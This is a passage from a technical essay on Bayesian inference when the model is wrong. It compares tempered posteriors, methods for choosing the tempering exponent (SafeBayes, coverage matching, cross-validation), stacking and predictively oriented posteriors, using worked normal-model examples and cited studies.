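Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly. A likelihood that averages over shifted and flipped copies of each picture doesn't match how people labelled the pictures, because they did not look at every copy and average their impressions. Better forecasts also don't show that a model is closer to the truth. For example, with four observations, the model with both variances wrong had a lower squared error than the model with only a wrong prior.

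Kapoor and colleagues also varied the augmentation while keeping the images and labels the same. With simple flips, $\lambda=1$ gave the lowest test loss. Random crops, alone or with flips, needed a $\lambda$ between 10 and 100, and a very diverse set of augmentations needed at least 10,000. Careful selection of images cannot account for these differences. But the experiment used the usual invalid likelihood, so it does not explain what Nabarro and colleagues found with valid ones.

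### Larger families

An analyst can enlarge the model family until it probably contains the data-generating distribution, instead of repairing one assumption at a time. The difficulty is then choosing a good prior, because many members of a large family fit the training data equally well but forecast differently.

Suppose the mean of an observation varies slightly with the input. At input $i$ it is $\theta+\delta_i$, where $\theta$ has variance 1 and each $\delta_i$ has variance 0.04, and the noise has variance 1. The analyst sees one observation at each of four inputs and predicts the observation at a fifth. The small family wrongly assumes the same mean at every input. The large family allows any mean at each input, so it contains the truth. Its prior gives each mean the correct variance, 1.04, but treats the means as independent.

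| Family | Contains the truth | Squared error, training point | Squared error, fifth input | Log loss, fifth input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean for all inputs | No | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| A separate mean for each input | Yes | 0.49 | 2.04 | 1.78 |

The large family fits the four observations more closely but forecasts the fifth much worse. Its members can have the same first four means and completely different fifth means, so the data provide no information about the fifth input. The forecast there is just the prior, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The small, false family's log loss is only 0.0004 higher than that of a prior that linked the means correctly. Enlarging the family removed this negligible error but introduced a serious one through the prior.

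Tempering would not help, since no value of $\lambda$ can make the four observations informative about the fifth mean.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied the same problem in neural networks with two layers of weights. They restricted the inner weights to a finite list of settings so they could calculate the posterior predictive exactly. Each setting contributes one normal distribution to the forecast, weighted by how well that setting explains the training data.

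One experiment used 200,000 settings drawn at random from a normal distribution. The number of settings that contributed noticeably to the forecast depended on the size of the network and the training set. For some small networks, up to 98% did. When the number of training points was close to the number of units in the hidden layer, a few settings often dominated. The forecasts were always narrower than before training, so the networks did learn something.

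Random draws might miss the best settings, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 settings that all had the same, nearly optimal, marginal likelihood. These settings still made different forecasts for new inputs, and the combined forecast could have several peaks. Its variance grew when they increased the number of inputs, hidden units and training points in proportion, partly because the number of weights grows much faster than the data. With 100 inputs, 70 hidden units and 70 training points, such a network has 7,070 weights. Doubling all three gives 140 training points and 28,140 weights.

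This experiment shows that a Bayesian network need not become more certain with more data if it grows with the data. It does not show that networks in ordinary use behave this way, because the prior gave probability only to settings constructed to fit equally well. Wide forecasts are also not necessarily an error. If the settings are equally plausible before seeing the data, the uncertainty is real. The forecasts are underconfident only if the analyst had reasons to favour some settings and left those reasons out of the prior.

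A larger family can also overfit, as it did when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed more covariates without correcting the assumption about noise.

Large families are especially vulnerable when new inputs differ from the training inputs. Suppose one pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. The weight attached to that pixel never affects a training forecast, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If the pixel is bright in a new image, each sampled network multiplies the brightness by a different random weight, which adds noise to the forecast. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would set that weight to zero, so the pixel would not affect the forecast.

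Kapoor and colleagues describe a second study by Izmailov's team, which found that Bayesian neural networks with standard priors can perform much worse after fairly small changes in the inputs, because the posterior does not narrow in some directions. The study proposed priors that depend on the training inputs, but these only partly solved the problem.

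## What does tempering the posterior repair?

An analyst who cannot find a better model can keep the wrong one and change λ. In the example with four observations, a well-chosen λ gives exactly the right posterior, but the forecasts made from it can still be badly wrong.

### The right posterior with the wrong forecast

The analyst assumes noise of variance $v$ where the real variance is 1. Raising a normal likelihood to the power $\lambda$ has the same effect on the posterior as dividing $v$ by $\lambda$, so the weight on the average of the observations becomes

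$$w=\frac{1}{1+v/\lambda}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+v}.$$

When $\lambda=v$, this equals the correct value, 0.5. An analyst who assumes $v=0.1$ needs $\lambda=0.1$, and one who assumes $v=10$ needs $\lambda=10$. The posterior variance is also correct, at 0.125, so the 95% interval for $\theta$ covers the true value 95% of the time.

But each member of the family still assumes noise of variance $v$, and the forecast averages the members. The forecast's variance is $v+0.125$, while its expected squared error is 1.125. Its 95% intervals cover about 62% of new observations when $v=0.1$ and nearly 100% when $v=10$.

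The analyst can correct the width by tempering the forecast as well, which means raising each member's density for the new observation to the power $\lambda$ and rescaling it. This turns a normal density with variance $v$ into one with variance $v/\lambda$, here 1, and makes the forecast identical to the correct model's. McLatchie and colleagues call this the twice-tempered predictive. A third option is to temper only the forecast.

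| Assumed $v$ | Tempered | $\lambda$ | $w$ | Squared error, new point | Stated variance | Coverage of 95% intervals | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing | 1 | 0.91 | 1.209 | 0.123 | 47% | 4.79 |
| 0.1 | Posterior | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.125 | 0.225 | 62% | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | Both | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 95% | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | Forecast | 0.084 | 0.91 | 1.209 | 1.209 | 95% | 1.51 |
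| 10 | Nothing | 1 | 0.09 | 1.209 | 10.23 | nearly 100% | 2.14 |
| 10 | Posterior | 10 | 0.50 | 1.125 | 10.125 | nearly 100% | 2.13 |
| 10 | Both | 10 | 0.50 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 95% | 1.48 |
| 10 | Forecast | 10.2 | 0.09 | 1.209 | 1.209 | 95% | 1.51 |

Tempering the posterior corrects the centre of the forecast, which fixes the overfitting or underfitting, while tempering the forecast corrects its width. For the analyst who assumes too much noise, correcting the centre alone lowers the log loss by only 0.01, because nearly all of the loss comes from the exaggerated noise. Tempering both corrects the forecast completely here because the model's only error is the wrong variance, which a single power can undo.

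### Why λ matters less with more data

With four observations, tempering with $\lambda=0.1$ raised the coverage of the low-noise forecast from 47% to 62%. With 100 observations, it raised coverage only from 46% to 48%. Tempering the posterior can widen the forecast only by widening the uncertainty about $\theta$, and with more data little of that uncertainty is left.

This is an instance of the large-sample result of McLatchie and colleagues, in which all $\lambda$ in a fixed range come to give practically the same forecast. Their theorem requires that parameters close to the least-wrong one give similar forecasts, and that both the posterior and the best-fitting parameter approach the least-wrong parameter as data accumulate. It bounds the distance between the tempered predictive and the plug-in predictive in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions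 give to any event. A similar result holds for KL divergence. Since the least-wrong member of a misspecified family is generally not calibrated, no $\lambda$ in the range can restore calibration.

The result still holds if $\lambda$ shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows. A tempered posterior behaves roughly like one based on $n\lambda$ observations, so it keeps narrowing if $n\lambda$ grows fast enough. If $\lambda$ falls like $1/n$, the posterior stops narrowing and the theorem no longer applies. This happens with Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior, which uses $\lambda=\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ for some constant $\alpha$, and its forecasts depend on $\alpha$ however large the sample.

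The theorem also does not rule out gains from tempering in small samples. In one of McLatchie's simulations the prior was centred on the true parameter, and setting $\lambda$ well below 1 gave better forecasts until the data outweighed the prior. Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions with easy points are another example, since the posterior there had not yet concentrated. Bayesian neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and it is unclear which hierarchical models do.

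In large samples, the width of an interval for a parameter is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so $\lambda$ affects the interval at every sample size.

### Tempering only the forecast

Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, considered tempering both the posterior and the forecast but chose to temper only the forecast, because the effect of a wrong posterior width vanishes with more data and the effect of a wrong noise assumption does not. This also saves computation, because the analyst does not have to recompute the posterior for every $\lambda$. The drawback is the uncorrected centre in the table above, which adds 0.03 to the log loss with four observations and much less with many.

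One method chooses $\lambda$ to make a particular percentile of the forecast accurate. Suppose the analyst wants an upper limit that 95% of new observations stay below. The algorithm resamples the data many times, computes the limit from each resampled data set, and counts the share of the original observations below it. It lowers $\lambda$ if the share is under 95%, raises it if the share is over, and repeats until the share reaches 95%.

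For normal data whose true variance is 2.5 times the assumed variance, the correct $\lambda$ is 0.4. The algorithm's $\lambda$ averaged 0.43 with 100 observations and 0.40 with 800, and the 95% prediction limits covered between 95% and 96% of new observations.

Wu and Martin also fitted a gamma model, which has a fairly thin tail, to heavy-tailed log-normal data. The ordinary 99% limit covered 93.9% of new observations and the calibrated one 98.9%. But the $\lambda$ needed averaged 0.67 for the 90% limit, 0.51 for the 95% limit and 0.32 for the 99% limit. A forecast tuned to one percentile is therefore wrong at the others, and Wu and Martin do not claim that tempering can recover the whole distribution.

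### SafeBayes

In the normal example an analyst who knew the right $\lambda$ would also know the right variance and could simply use it. In practice $\lambda$ has to come from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen use SafeBayes, an algorithm that Grünwald had introduced in 2012. It works as follows:

1. List candidate values of $\lambda$, starting at 1 and going down.
2. For each $\lambda$, compute the tempered posterior from the first $i-1$ observations.
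3. Find the log loss of every member on observation $i$, and average these losses over that posterior.
4. Add up the averages for all $i$, and pick the $\lambda$ with the smallest total.

The third step departs from the usual practice of scoring the averaged forecast. The two scores are

$$\underbrace{-\ln\mathbb{E}_\lambda[p(y_i\mid\theta)]}_{\text{loss of the average}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\lambda[-\ln p(y_i\mid\theta)]}_{\text{average of the losses}}.$$

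When Grünwald and van Ommen chose $\lambda$ by the first score, they got values close to 1 and no better predictions, because an average of bad members can have a good log loss. The two scores are close only when the members' predictions largely agree, so SafeBayes avoids values of $\lambda$ that spread the posterior over members with conflicting predictions. On the polynomial data with easy points, it chose about 0.4, and the fit was close to flat, as it should have been.

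For the four observations, where the noise variance is fixed, the SafeBayes score for each observation is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac{(y_i-m)^2+s^2}{2v},$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the tempered posterior for $\theta$. With $v=0.1$ the expected total is lowest at $\lambda\approx0.20$, about twice the correct value, because the $s^2$ term rewards a narrow posterior. A variant scores only the posterior mean, which removes that term, and its expected total is lowest at exactly 0.1. With a flat prior $\lambda$ has no effect on $m$, so the original version simply picks the largest value on the list, 1.

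SafeBayes is designed for good predictions from individual members of the model, not for correct coverage. It also tries no likelihood exponent above 1, so it cannot help an analyst whose posterior underfits.

### Matching information, spread or coverage

Other methods choose $\lambda$ by matching some property of the posterior to a target. Wu and Martin compared three of them with SafeBayes in their earlier article.

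Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker match information. They choose $\lambda$ so that an observation is expected to move the prior as much as it would if the least-wrong member had generated the data. For the normal model this gives

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{v+c}{1+c}},$$

where $c$ is the average squared distance between the true mean and draws from the prior. If the true mean is 0.5, then $c=0.5$, and $v=0.1$ gives $\lambda=0.63$ where 0.1 is needed. The wider the prior, the closer the result is to 1.

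Simon Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to the real variation of the best-fitting parameter. With $H$ and $V$ as defined for the sandwich covariance, their choice is

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HV^{-1}H)}{\mathrm{tr}(H)},$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single parameter it reduces to $H/V$, which is $v$ in the normal example and therefore exactly right. With several parameters it is a compromise between them.

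Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin choose $\lambda$ to match the coverage of credible regions to their stated level. They resample the data, compute a 95% region from each resampled data set, and adjust $\lambda$ until 95% of these regions contain the best-fitting parameter of the original data.

On normal data with a slightly wrong variance, all four methods gave nearly correct coverage. As the error in the variance grew, coverage fell well below 95% for SafeBayes and information matching, while the other two methods kept it at 95%. In linear regressions where the noise depended strongly on an input, only coverage matching reached 95%. Heavy-tailed noise caused few problems for any method. The average squared error of the estimated coefficients hardly differed between methods, so in these regressions $\lambda$ affected the width of the posterior but barely moved its centre.

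Coverage matching performed best in Wu and Martin's comparison, but they acknowledge that judging methods by coverage favours it. It also has no formal proof. In one example, they used a logistic regression to estimate how much a patient's diagnostic score must improve before the patient feels better. When the curve in the model was badly wrong, every method, including coverage matching, gave poor coverage, because the estimate was biased and widening the posterior around the wrong value helps only so much. They then replaced the likelihood with a loss that defines the required improvement directly. With this loss, coverage matching reached 95% coverage, while SafeBayes chose too large a $\lambda$ and its intervals were too narrow.

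### Choosing λ by its forecasts

Cross-validation, which an analyst who cares about forecasts might prefer, is a bad way to choose $\lambda$ for the analyst who assumes $v=0.1$. It leaves out each observation in turn and picks the $\lambda$ whose forecasts of the missing observations have the lowest log loss. The expected log loss on a new observation is 2.67 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 2.18 at $\lambda=0$, where the posterior equals the prior and ignores the data. The forecast is so much too narrow that spreading $\theta$ as widely as possible lowers the loss more than learning where $\theta$ is. This is true for any number of observations.

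Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found the same tendency in regression. They simulated 1,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes and fitted a model that left out a relevant input, so the unexplained variance was 2 where the model assumed 1. The $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validated log loss fell roughly like $1/n$. At that rate the posterior never narrows, so it can keep making up for the missing variance, but the analyst is no more certain about the coefficients with 5,000 observations than with 100.

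When the model was correct, the same method chose an effectively infinite $\lambda$ (the plug-in predictive) in about half of the data sets and a small, shrinking one in the rest. Invariance makes the choice erratic, since nearly all values of $\lambda$ give equally good forecasts and chance decides between them. Leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error and SafeBayes chose values that settled near a constant in both cases.

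The pattern depends on the data. Ray and colleagues also fitted three models to subsamples from a survey of the wages of 28,155 American men. Minimizing cross-validated log loss always gave an infinite $\lambda$, even for the models that left out a relevant variable.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, put a prior on $\lambda$, compute the tempered posterior from the training data, and then use held-out data to update the prior. They score the held-out observations separately when the goal is forecasting, and jointly when the goal is for the posterior to cover the least-wrong parameter.

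The two scores can be lowest at different values of $\lambda$. With $v=0.1$ and plenty of held-out data, the separate score is lowest on average at $\lambda=0$, as in cross-validation, while the joint score is lowest at $\lambda=0.1$, which gives the correct posterior. A large joint sample determines $\theta$ precisely, so the joint score is lower when the posterior has the correct centre and spread, whereas the score for a single observation depends mostly on the assumed noise.

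Lee and colleagues accept McLatchie's theorem but consider a different limit, in which the training set stays fixed and the held-out set grows, so the data keep adding information about $\lambda$. Many of their models also combine several data sets, and some gain new unknowns with each observation, so the posterior need not concentrate.

### A check that cannot see λ

In 2024, Schyan Zafar and Geoff Nicholls proposed choosing $\lambda$ by a posterior predictive check. For each $\lambda$, the p-value is the share of simulated data sets that fit worse than the real data, and they choose the smallest $\lambda$ whose p-value is at least 0.10. The method gave promising results on a complex model of how word meanings change.

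Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, showed that it cannot work for ordinary linear regression with normal noise and a standard uninformative prior. Suppose the analyst fixes the variance at $v$ and uses a flat prior. The p-value is then

$$P\Big(\chi^2_n>\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{v}\Big)$$

for every $\lambda$, where RSS is the sum of squared distances between the data and the best fit and $\chi^2_n$ is a sum of $n$ squared standard normal variables. The best fit does not depend on $\lambda$. Each simulated data set is compared with the parameter that generated it, so its misfit depends only on the noise.

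The observations 0.2, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 have an RSS of 2.06. Under a flat prior the p-value is about 0.0004 for $v=0.1$ and 0.995 for $v=10$. The check detects that $v=0.1$ is too small, but it rejects every $\lambda$. For $v=10$ it accepts every $\lambda$ and returns the smallest on the list, although an analyst using $v=10$ needs a larger one.

If the analyst learns the variance instead, the p-value depends only on the sample size, the number of coefficients and $\lambda$, so the choice of $\lambda$ is settled before anyone sees the data. In Le's simulations, the chosen $\lambda$ was the smallest candidate, 0.1, and the 90% forecast intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times too wide, with 97% to 99% coverage.

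The exact result does not extend to informative priors, where the centre of the posterior moves with $\lambda$, or to models without normal noise, including the one Zafar and Nicholls studied. Le cautions that a check is not necessarily a good way to choose $\lambda$ just because its result varies with the data.

### A Bayesian posterior for another model

The tempered likelihood does not integrate to one over possible data, so critics object that a tempered posterior is not properly Bayesian. Zhang replies that it is the ordinary posterior of a different model, extending an earlier argument about classification. For an observation $y$ with input $x$, let

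$$c(x,\theta)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)^\lambda\,dy,\qquad q(y\mid x,\theta)=\frac{p(y\mid x,\theta)^\lambda}{c(x,\theta)}.$$

The new likelihood $q$ does integrate to one. Since $p^\lambda=c\,q$, the tempered posterior is proportional to

$$\underbrace{p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n c(x_i,\theta)}_{\text{new prior}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^n q(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)}_{\text{new likelihood}}.$$

For normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$,

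$$p^\lambda\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda\,(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

so $q$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$. (The thesis prints $\sigma^2/\lambda^2$, which is a slip.) If $\sigma^2$ is fixed, $c$ does not depend on $\theta$ and the prior stays as it was. This explains why $\lambda=v$ gave the right posterior for the four observations, since tempering replaced the assumed variance $v$ with the true one.

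However, people usually forecast from a tempered posterior by averaging the original $p$, and Zhang also measures test loss with $p$. The new model's posterior predictive would average $q$, which in the normal example gives the twice-tempered predictive. An analyst who accepts the reinterpretation should temper the forecast, and John Aitchison's theorem does not support the usual practice of averaging $p$ over the new posterior.

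The new prior is harder to defend when $c$ depends on $\theta$. For a coin with chance of heads $\theta$,

$$c(\theta)=\theta^\lambda+(1-\theta)^\lambda.$$

At $\lambda=2$ this is 0.82 for $\theta=0.9$ and 0.5 for $\theta=0.5$. An analyst who starts from a flat prior must therefore favour 0.9 over 0.5 before tossing the coin, by 1.64 to 1 if one toss is planned, 141 to 1 if ten are planned, and nearly 20,000 to 1 if twenty are planned.

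Something similar happens in regression with an unknown noise variance $\gamma$. Tempering multiplies the prior on $\gamma$ by $\gamma^{-n(\lambda-1)/2}$, which doesn't depend on the outcomes (the thesis omits the division by 2). With 100 observations and $\lambda=2$, halving $\gamma$ multiplies this factor by $2^{50}$, about a thousand trillion.

The prior's dependence on the inputs is not a serious fault, because in regression and classification the analyst usually knows the inputs before the outcomes, and inputs can carry information, as when people collect only pictures that are easy to label. The dependence on sample size is a real problem, because the number of tosses someone plans to make normally carries no information about the coin. If the analyst makes ten tosses and later decides on ten more, the posterior after all twenty tosses is not the first posterior updated under the same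 model, because the prior has changed.

The claim is fully convincing for normal noise of fixed variance, where tempering only corrects the value of that variance. In other models the algebra still holds, but few analysts would have chosen the new prior to describe their beliefs. A good forecast from a tempered posterior is evidence that the combination of likelihood and prior works on those data, but it lends little support to the prior alone.

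Grünwald and van Ommen have a different construction, which Wu and Martin describe. It keeps the original prior and uses the densities

$$p^*(y)\left(\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y\mid\theta^*)}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where $p^*$ is the data-generating distribution and $\theta^*$ the least-wrong parameter. At $\theta=\theta^*$ the density is $p^*$ itself, so this model is correctly specified, and its ordinary posterior is the tempered posterior of the original model. It is a genuine probability model only if none of the densities integrates to more than one. In the normal example that requires $\lambda\le v$, so an analyst who assumes $v=0.1$ needs a $\lambda$ of 0.1 or less. Nobody can forecast with this model, since writing it down requires knowing $p^*$, but it shows why a small enough $\lambda$ can stop a posterior from settling on bad members of a wrong family.

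## Can a posterior be chosen for its predictions?

Tempering changes how tightly a posterior concentrates, but the posterior still favours the members of the family that forecast best individually. When the family is misspecified, a mixture of members that individually forecast badly may forecast better than the best single member.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, constructed an example with 1,000 points scattered evenly over a square. Points in the top left quarter are always class 0, and points in the bottom right are always class 1. Each point in the other two quarters is equally likely to be either class. The model is a logistic regression, which separates the classes with one straight boundary.

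Suppose one member of this family has a steep vertical boundary and predicts class 1 to the right of it, and another has a steep horizontal boundary and predicts class 1 below it. Each gives a probability of 99% to the class it predicts. Both predict the correct class in the top left and bottom right quarters. Their predictions are opposite in the other two quarters, so an even mixture of them gives 50% there, which is correct.

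| Forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| Either steep boundary alone | 1.16 |
| Best single logistic regression | about 0.47 |
| Even mixture of the two steep boundaries | 0.352 |
| Lowest possible | 0.347 |

The best single member has a gentler, diagonal boundary. The Bayesian posterior concentrated on one boundary and was overconfident in the two random quarters. It gave little weight to the steep boundaries because each performs poorly on its own.

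### The loss of an average and the average loss

Let $\rho$ be any distribution over the parameter, and let $\rho_y$ be the result of updating $\rho$ on an outcome $y$ by Bayes' rule. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\rho[-\ln p(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{members' average loss}}-\underbrace{\big(-\ln\mathbb{E}_\rho[p(y\mid\theta)]\big)}_{\text{loss of their mixture}}=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_y)\ge 0.$$

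This follows from taking the logarithm of $\rho/\rho_y$, where $\rho_y(\theta)=\rho(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)/\mathbb{E}_\rho[p(y\mid\theta)]$, and averaging it over $\rho$. The inequality is an instance of Jensen's inequality, and the difference between its two sides is called the Jensen gap. The gap is zero if all the members give $y$ the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities spread out. For the two steep boundaries, the gap is zero in the quarters where they predict the same label and 1.61 where they predict opposite labels, so it averages 0.81.

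As data accumulate, the prior matters less and Bayes' rule comes to minimise only the members' average loss. An average cannot be lower than its smallest element, so this loss is lowest when all the probability is on the least-wrong parameter. The Jensen gap plays no part in this calculation.

### A bound that rewards disagreement

Masegosa analysed the problem with PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how badly a weighted collection of models can do on new data. They hold with high probability over the draw of the training data. One such bound is

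$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)+\text{constant}}{n},$$

where $L$ is a member's expected log loss, $\hat L$ is its training loss per observation and $p$ is the prior. The Bayesian posterior minimises the right side. But the left side is the members' average loss, which is itself only an upper bound on the loss of their mixture. Masegosa calls this a first-order bound, and it is loose when the members disagree.

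His second-order bound subtracts a measure of disagreement:

$$\mathbb{V}(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[(p(y\mid\theta)-\mathbb{E}_\rho[p(y\mid\theta)])^2\big]}{2\max_\theta p(y\mid\theta)^2}\right].$$

The analyst then looks for the $\rho$ that minimizes training loss, minus disagreement on the training data, plus $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)/n$. Masegosa proved that, with unlimited data, the resulting mixture forecasts at least as well as the least-wrong parameter, and equally well if the model is correct. When it does strictly better is an open question. He also used a tighter measure of disagreement, but could not derive a PAC-Bayes bound for it.

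Both measures can be much smaller than the real gap. For the steep boundaries, the gap is 0.81, but $\mathbb{V}$ is 0.06 and the tighter measure is 0.15. The mixture of steep boundaries therefore still has a corrected loss of about 1.0, and the method would prefer the diagonal boundary.

Masegosa's experiments show partial gains of this kind. He fitted a straight line to 100 points, assuming a noise variance of 1 when the real noise was much larger. (The paper gives the real variance as 5, but its scores are consistent with a standard deviation of 5.) The test log loss was 14.25 for the best single line, 13.09 for the Bayesian posterior, 10.56 for the second-order method and 7.89 for the tighter version. A mixture of lines with widely spread intercepts could have reached about 3.

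He also trained small neural networks to classify images of clothing. The log loss per image was 0.424 for the best single network, 0.360 for an approximate Bayesian posterior and 0.356 for the tighter second-order posterior. An ensemble of three networks trained with the tighter measure had a loss of 0.348. These networks started from identical weights and trained on the same data in the same order, so only the reward for disagreement could make them differ. On CIFAR-10, none of the approximate posteriors beat the single network, but the ensemble of three lowered the loss from 1.83 to 1.76.

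When the straight-line model was correct, all the methods scored between 1.41 and 1.43. In a second test with a correct model, a neural network fitted to a sine curve, the ensembles had losses above 2.5, compared with 1.41 for a single network.

Masegosa tries to avoid the concentration on the best individual members that SafeBayes aims for, because he regards it as the main reason Bayesian forecasts are poor under misspecification.

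### Stacking

With a short list of models, an analyst can choose the weights directly. Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992, originally did this for point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole distributions. The analyst fits each model separately and then chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),$$

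where $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. Leaving out each observation in turn prevents a model from gaining weight by memorising the data. Yao and colleagues avoid refitting every model $n$ times by reweighting draws from a single fit. If the logarithm were inside the sum over models, the best choice would always be a single model.

In one example from "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions" (Yao et al., 2018), the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models have the same variance and means 1, 2, and so on up to 8. Bayesian model averaging eventually gives all its weight to the model with mean 3, whose expected log loss is 0.080 above the true distribution's. A mixture with weights of about 0.62 on mean 3 and 0.38 on mean 4 reduces the excess to 0.011. Stacking approaches this mixture as data accumulate.

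Stacking is also less sensitive to duplicate models than Bayesian averaging. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the model with mean 4, Bayesian averaging gave that mean more weight and its forecasts got worse, while stacking barely changed. A stacking weight is therefore not evidence that a model is true. Reichelt and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of the probability that a new observation comes from that model, rather than the probability that the model generated all the data.

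Yao and colleagues cite a 2003 article by Bertrand Clarke for the finding that stacking typically has lower squared error than Bayesian averaging. This does not surprise them, because averaging was not designed to minimise that error. Clarke also argued that the benefit of stacking point forecasts depends only on the range of forecasts the models can produce in combination, so he recommended including models that differ from one another. Yao and colleagues found in a simulation that stacking still did well with highly correlated models.

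John Aitchison's theorem guarantees that Bayesian averaging has the advantage when the true model is on the list and the priors are right. It can lose that advantage when the priors are poor, even if the true model is included. In another simulation, the list was 15 nested regressions that included the true model, and with many observations nearly every method settled on it. Bayesian averaging did much worse, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the priors on the coefficients. When each model contained only one of the 15 predictors, so that all were wrong, stacking did best even with small samples.

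Clarke also suggested relaxing the constraint on the weights. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) describes later work on weights that need not sum to one, which might improve forecasts when the true model is off the list. For the two regressions that each used one of two relevant predictors, an equal average had an expected squared error of 1.125. Weights of 1 and 1 add the two predictors' effects, which reproduces the true mean and lowers the error to 1. Unlike weights on point forecasts, weights on distributions must sum to one, because otherwise the mixture would not be a distribution.

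### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues apply the same idea to all the members of a continuous family. With log loss, the two posteriors minimise

$$\underbrace{-\sum_i\mathbb{E}_\rho[\ln p(y_i\mid\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)}_{\text{Bayes}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{-\sum_i\ln\mathbb{E}_\rho[p(y_i\mid\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)}_{\text{predictively oriented}}.$$

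The two versions differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The Bayesian version gives every observation the same weight in fitting every member. The other multiplies that weight by $p(y_i\mid\theta)/\mathbb{E}_\rho[p(y_i\mid\theta)]$, so an observation counts more for members that assign it a higher likelihood than the mixture does. Different members can then specialise in different parts of the data.

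A normal model with the wrong noise variance shows what choosing a posterior for its predictions can repair. Suppose the analyst has plenty of data with mean 0 and variance 1, and assumes the variance is $v$.

| Assumed $v$ | Spread of $\theta$ in the best mixture (variance) | Log loss, best single member | Log loss, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.77 | 1.42 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
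| 10 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

At $v=0.1$, spreading the means with variance 0.9 adds the missing noise and gives exactly the right forecast. At $v=10$, every member is already too wide, and mixing can only widen the forecast. Choosing the posterior for its forecasts therefore corrects overconfidence here but not underconfidence.

McLatchie and colleagues tested normal models on one data set that fitted the model and three that did not. They scored forecasts by a measure of distance between distributions instead of log loss, and compared their predictively oriented posterior with one that scored the members individually. The two behaved alike when the model was correct, but only the predictively oriented posterior gave reasonable forecasts when it was wrong. In a regression where one coefficient was randomly 2 or −2 for each observation, it could recover both values, which no single regression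 can represent.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, the new posterior forecasts almost as well as the usual kind in large samples if the model is correct, and strictly better if some mixture beats every single member. If a mixture can match the data-generating distribution exactly, the forecast converges to that distribution. Their proof that the posterior itself settles on the best mixture covers only this case, though their experiments suggest that it does so more generally. The proofs assume that the total weight on the data grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, more slowly than in the formula above, so they do not directly cover the version closest to Bayes' rule.

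A test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars involved predicting redshift, the stretching of light towards longer wavelengths, from brightness in several colours. The distribution of redshifts has a long tail. The Bayesian intervals were overconfident at stated levels above 90%, while the predictively oriented intervals had much better coverage.

### Using the contrast to detect misspecification

If the two posteriors agree when the model is right and differ when it is wrong, the difference can serve as a test. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, compute both and measure the distance between their forecasts. They then simulate data sets from the fitted model and repeat the calculation on each to judge whether the original distance is too large to be chance.

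In simulated regressions, the distance was far outside the range expected by chance when the model was wrong. Errors in the model were easier to detect with more data and harder with more parameters. Liu and colleagues gave conditions under which the false alarm rate is correct in large samples. These conditions cover only regressions that are linear in their parameters, and they exclude normal priors. One condition depends on how fast the new posterior concentrates, which is not yet well understood.

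They also simulated a seismic survey, in which 16 sensors record how long waves take to travel through the ground. The model had 256 travel times and 441 unknown wave speeds, one for each cell of a grid. With the correct sensor positions, the two posteriors looked almost identical. With wrong positions they clearly differed. The Bayesian posterior was overconfident near the sensors but wider than the other posterior near the centre. Simulating many new data sets would have taken too much computation, so Liu and colleagues only compared the posteriors by eye. The comparison took about twice as much computation as the Bayesian posterior alone.

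The normal example suggests that comparing the two posteriors can miss an error. An analyst who assumes $v=10$ gets nearly the same forecast from both in large samples, so the comparison should not reveal that the forecast is far too wide. A posterior predictive check can catch this error, because the observed data would be much less scattered than the simulated data.

### Costs

The spread of the new posterior does not measure uncertainty about a fixed quantity. With $v=0.1$ and 10,000 observations, an analyst can know the mean of the data to within about 0.02, but a 95% interval from the best mixture extends 1.86 on either side. That interval is useful as part of a forecast, but it overstates the uncertainty about the mean.

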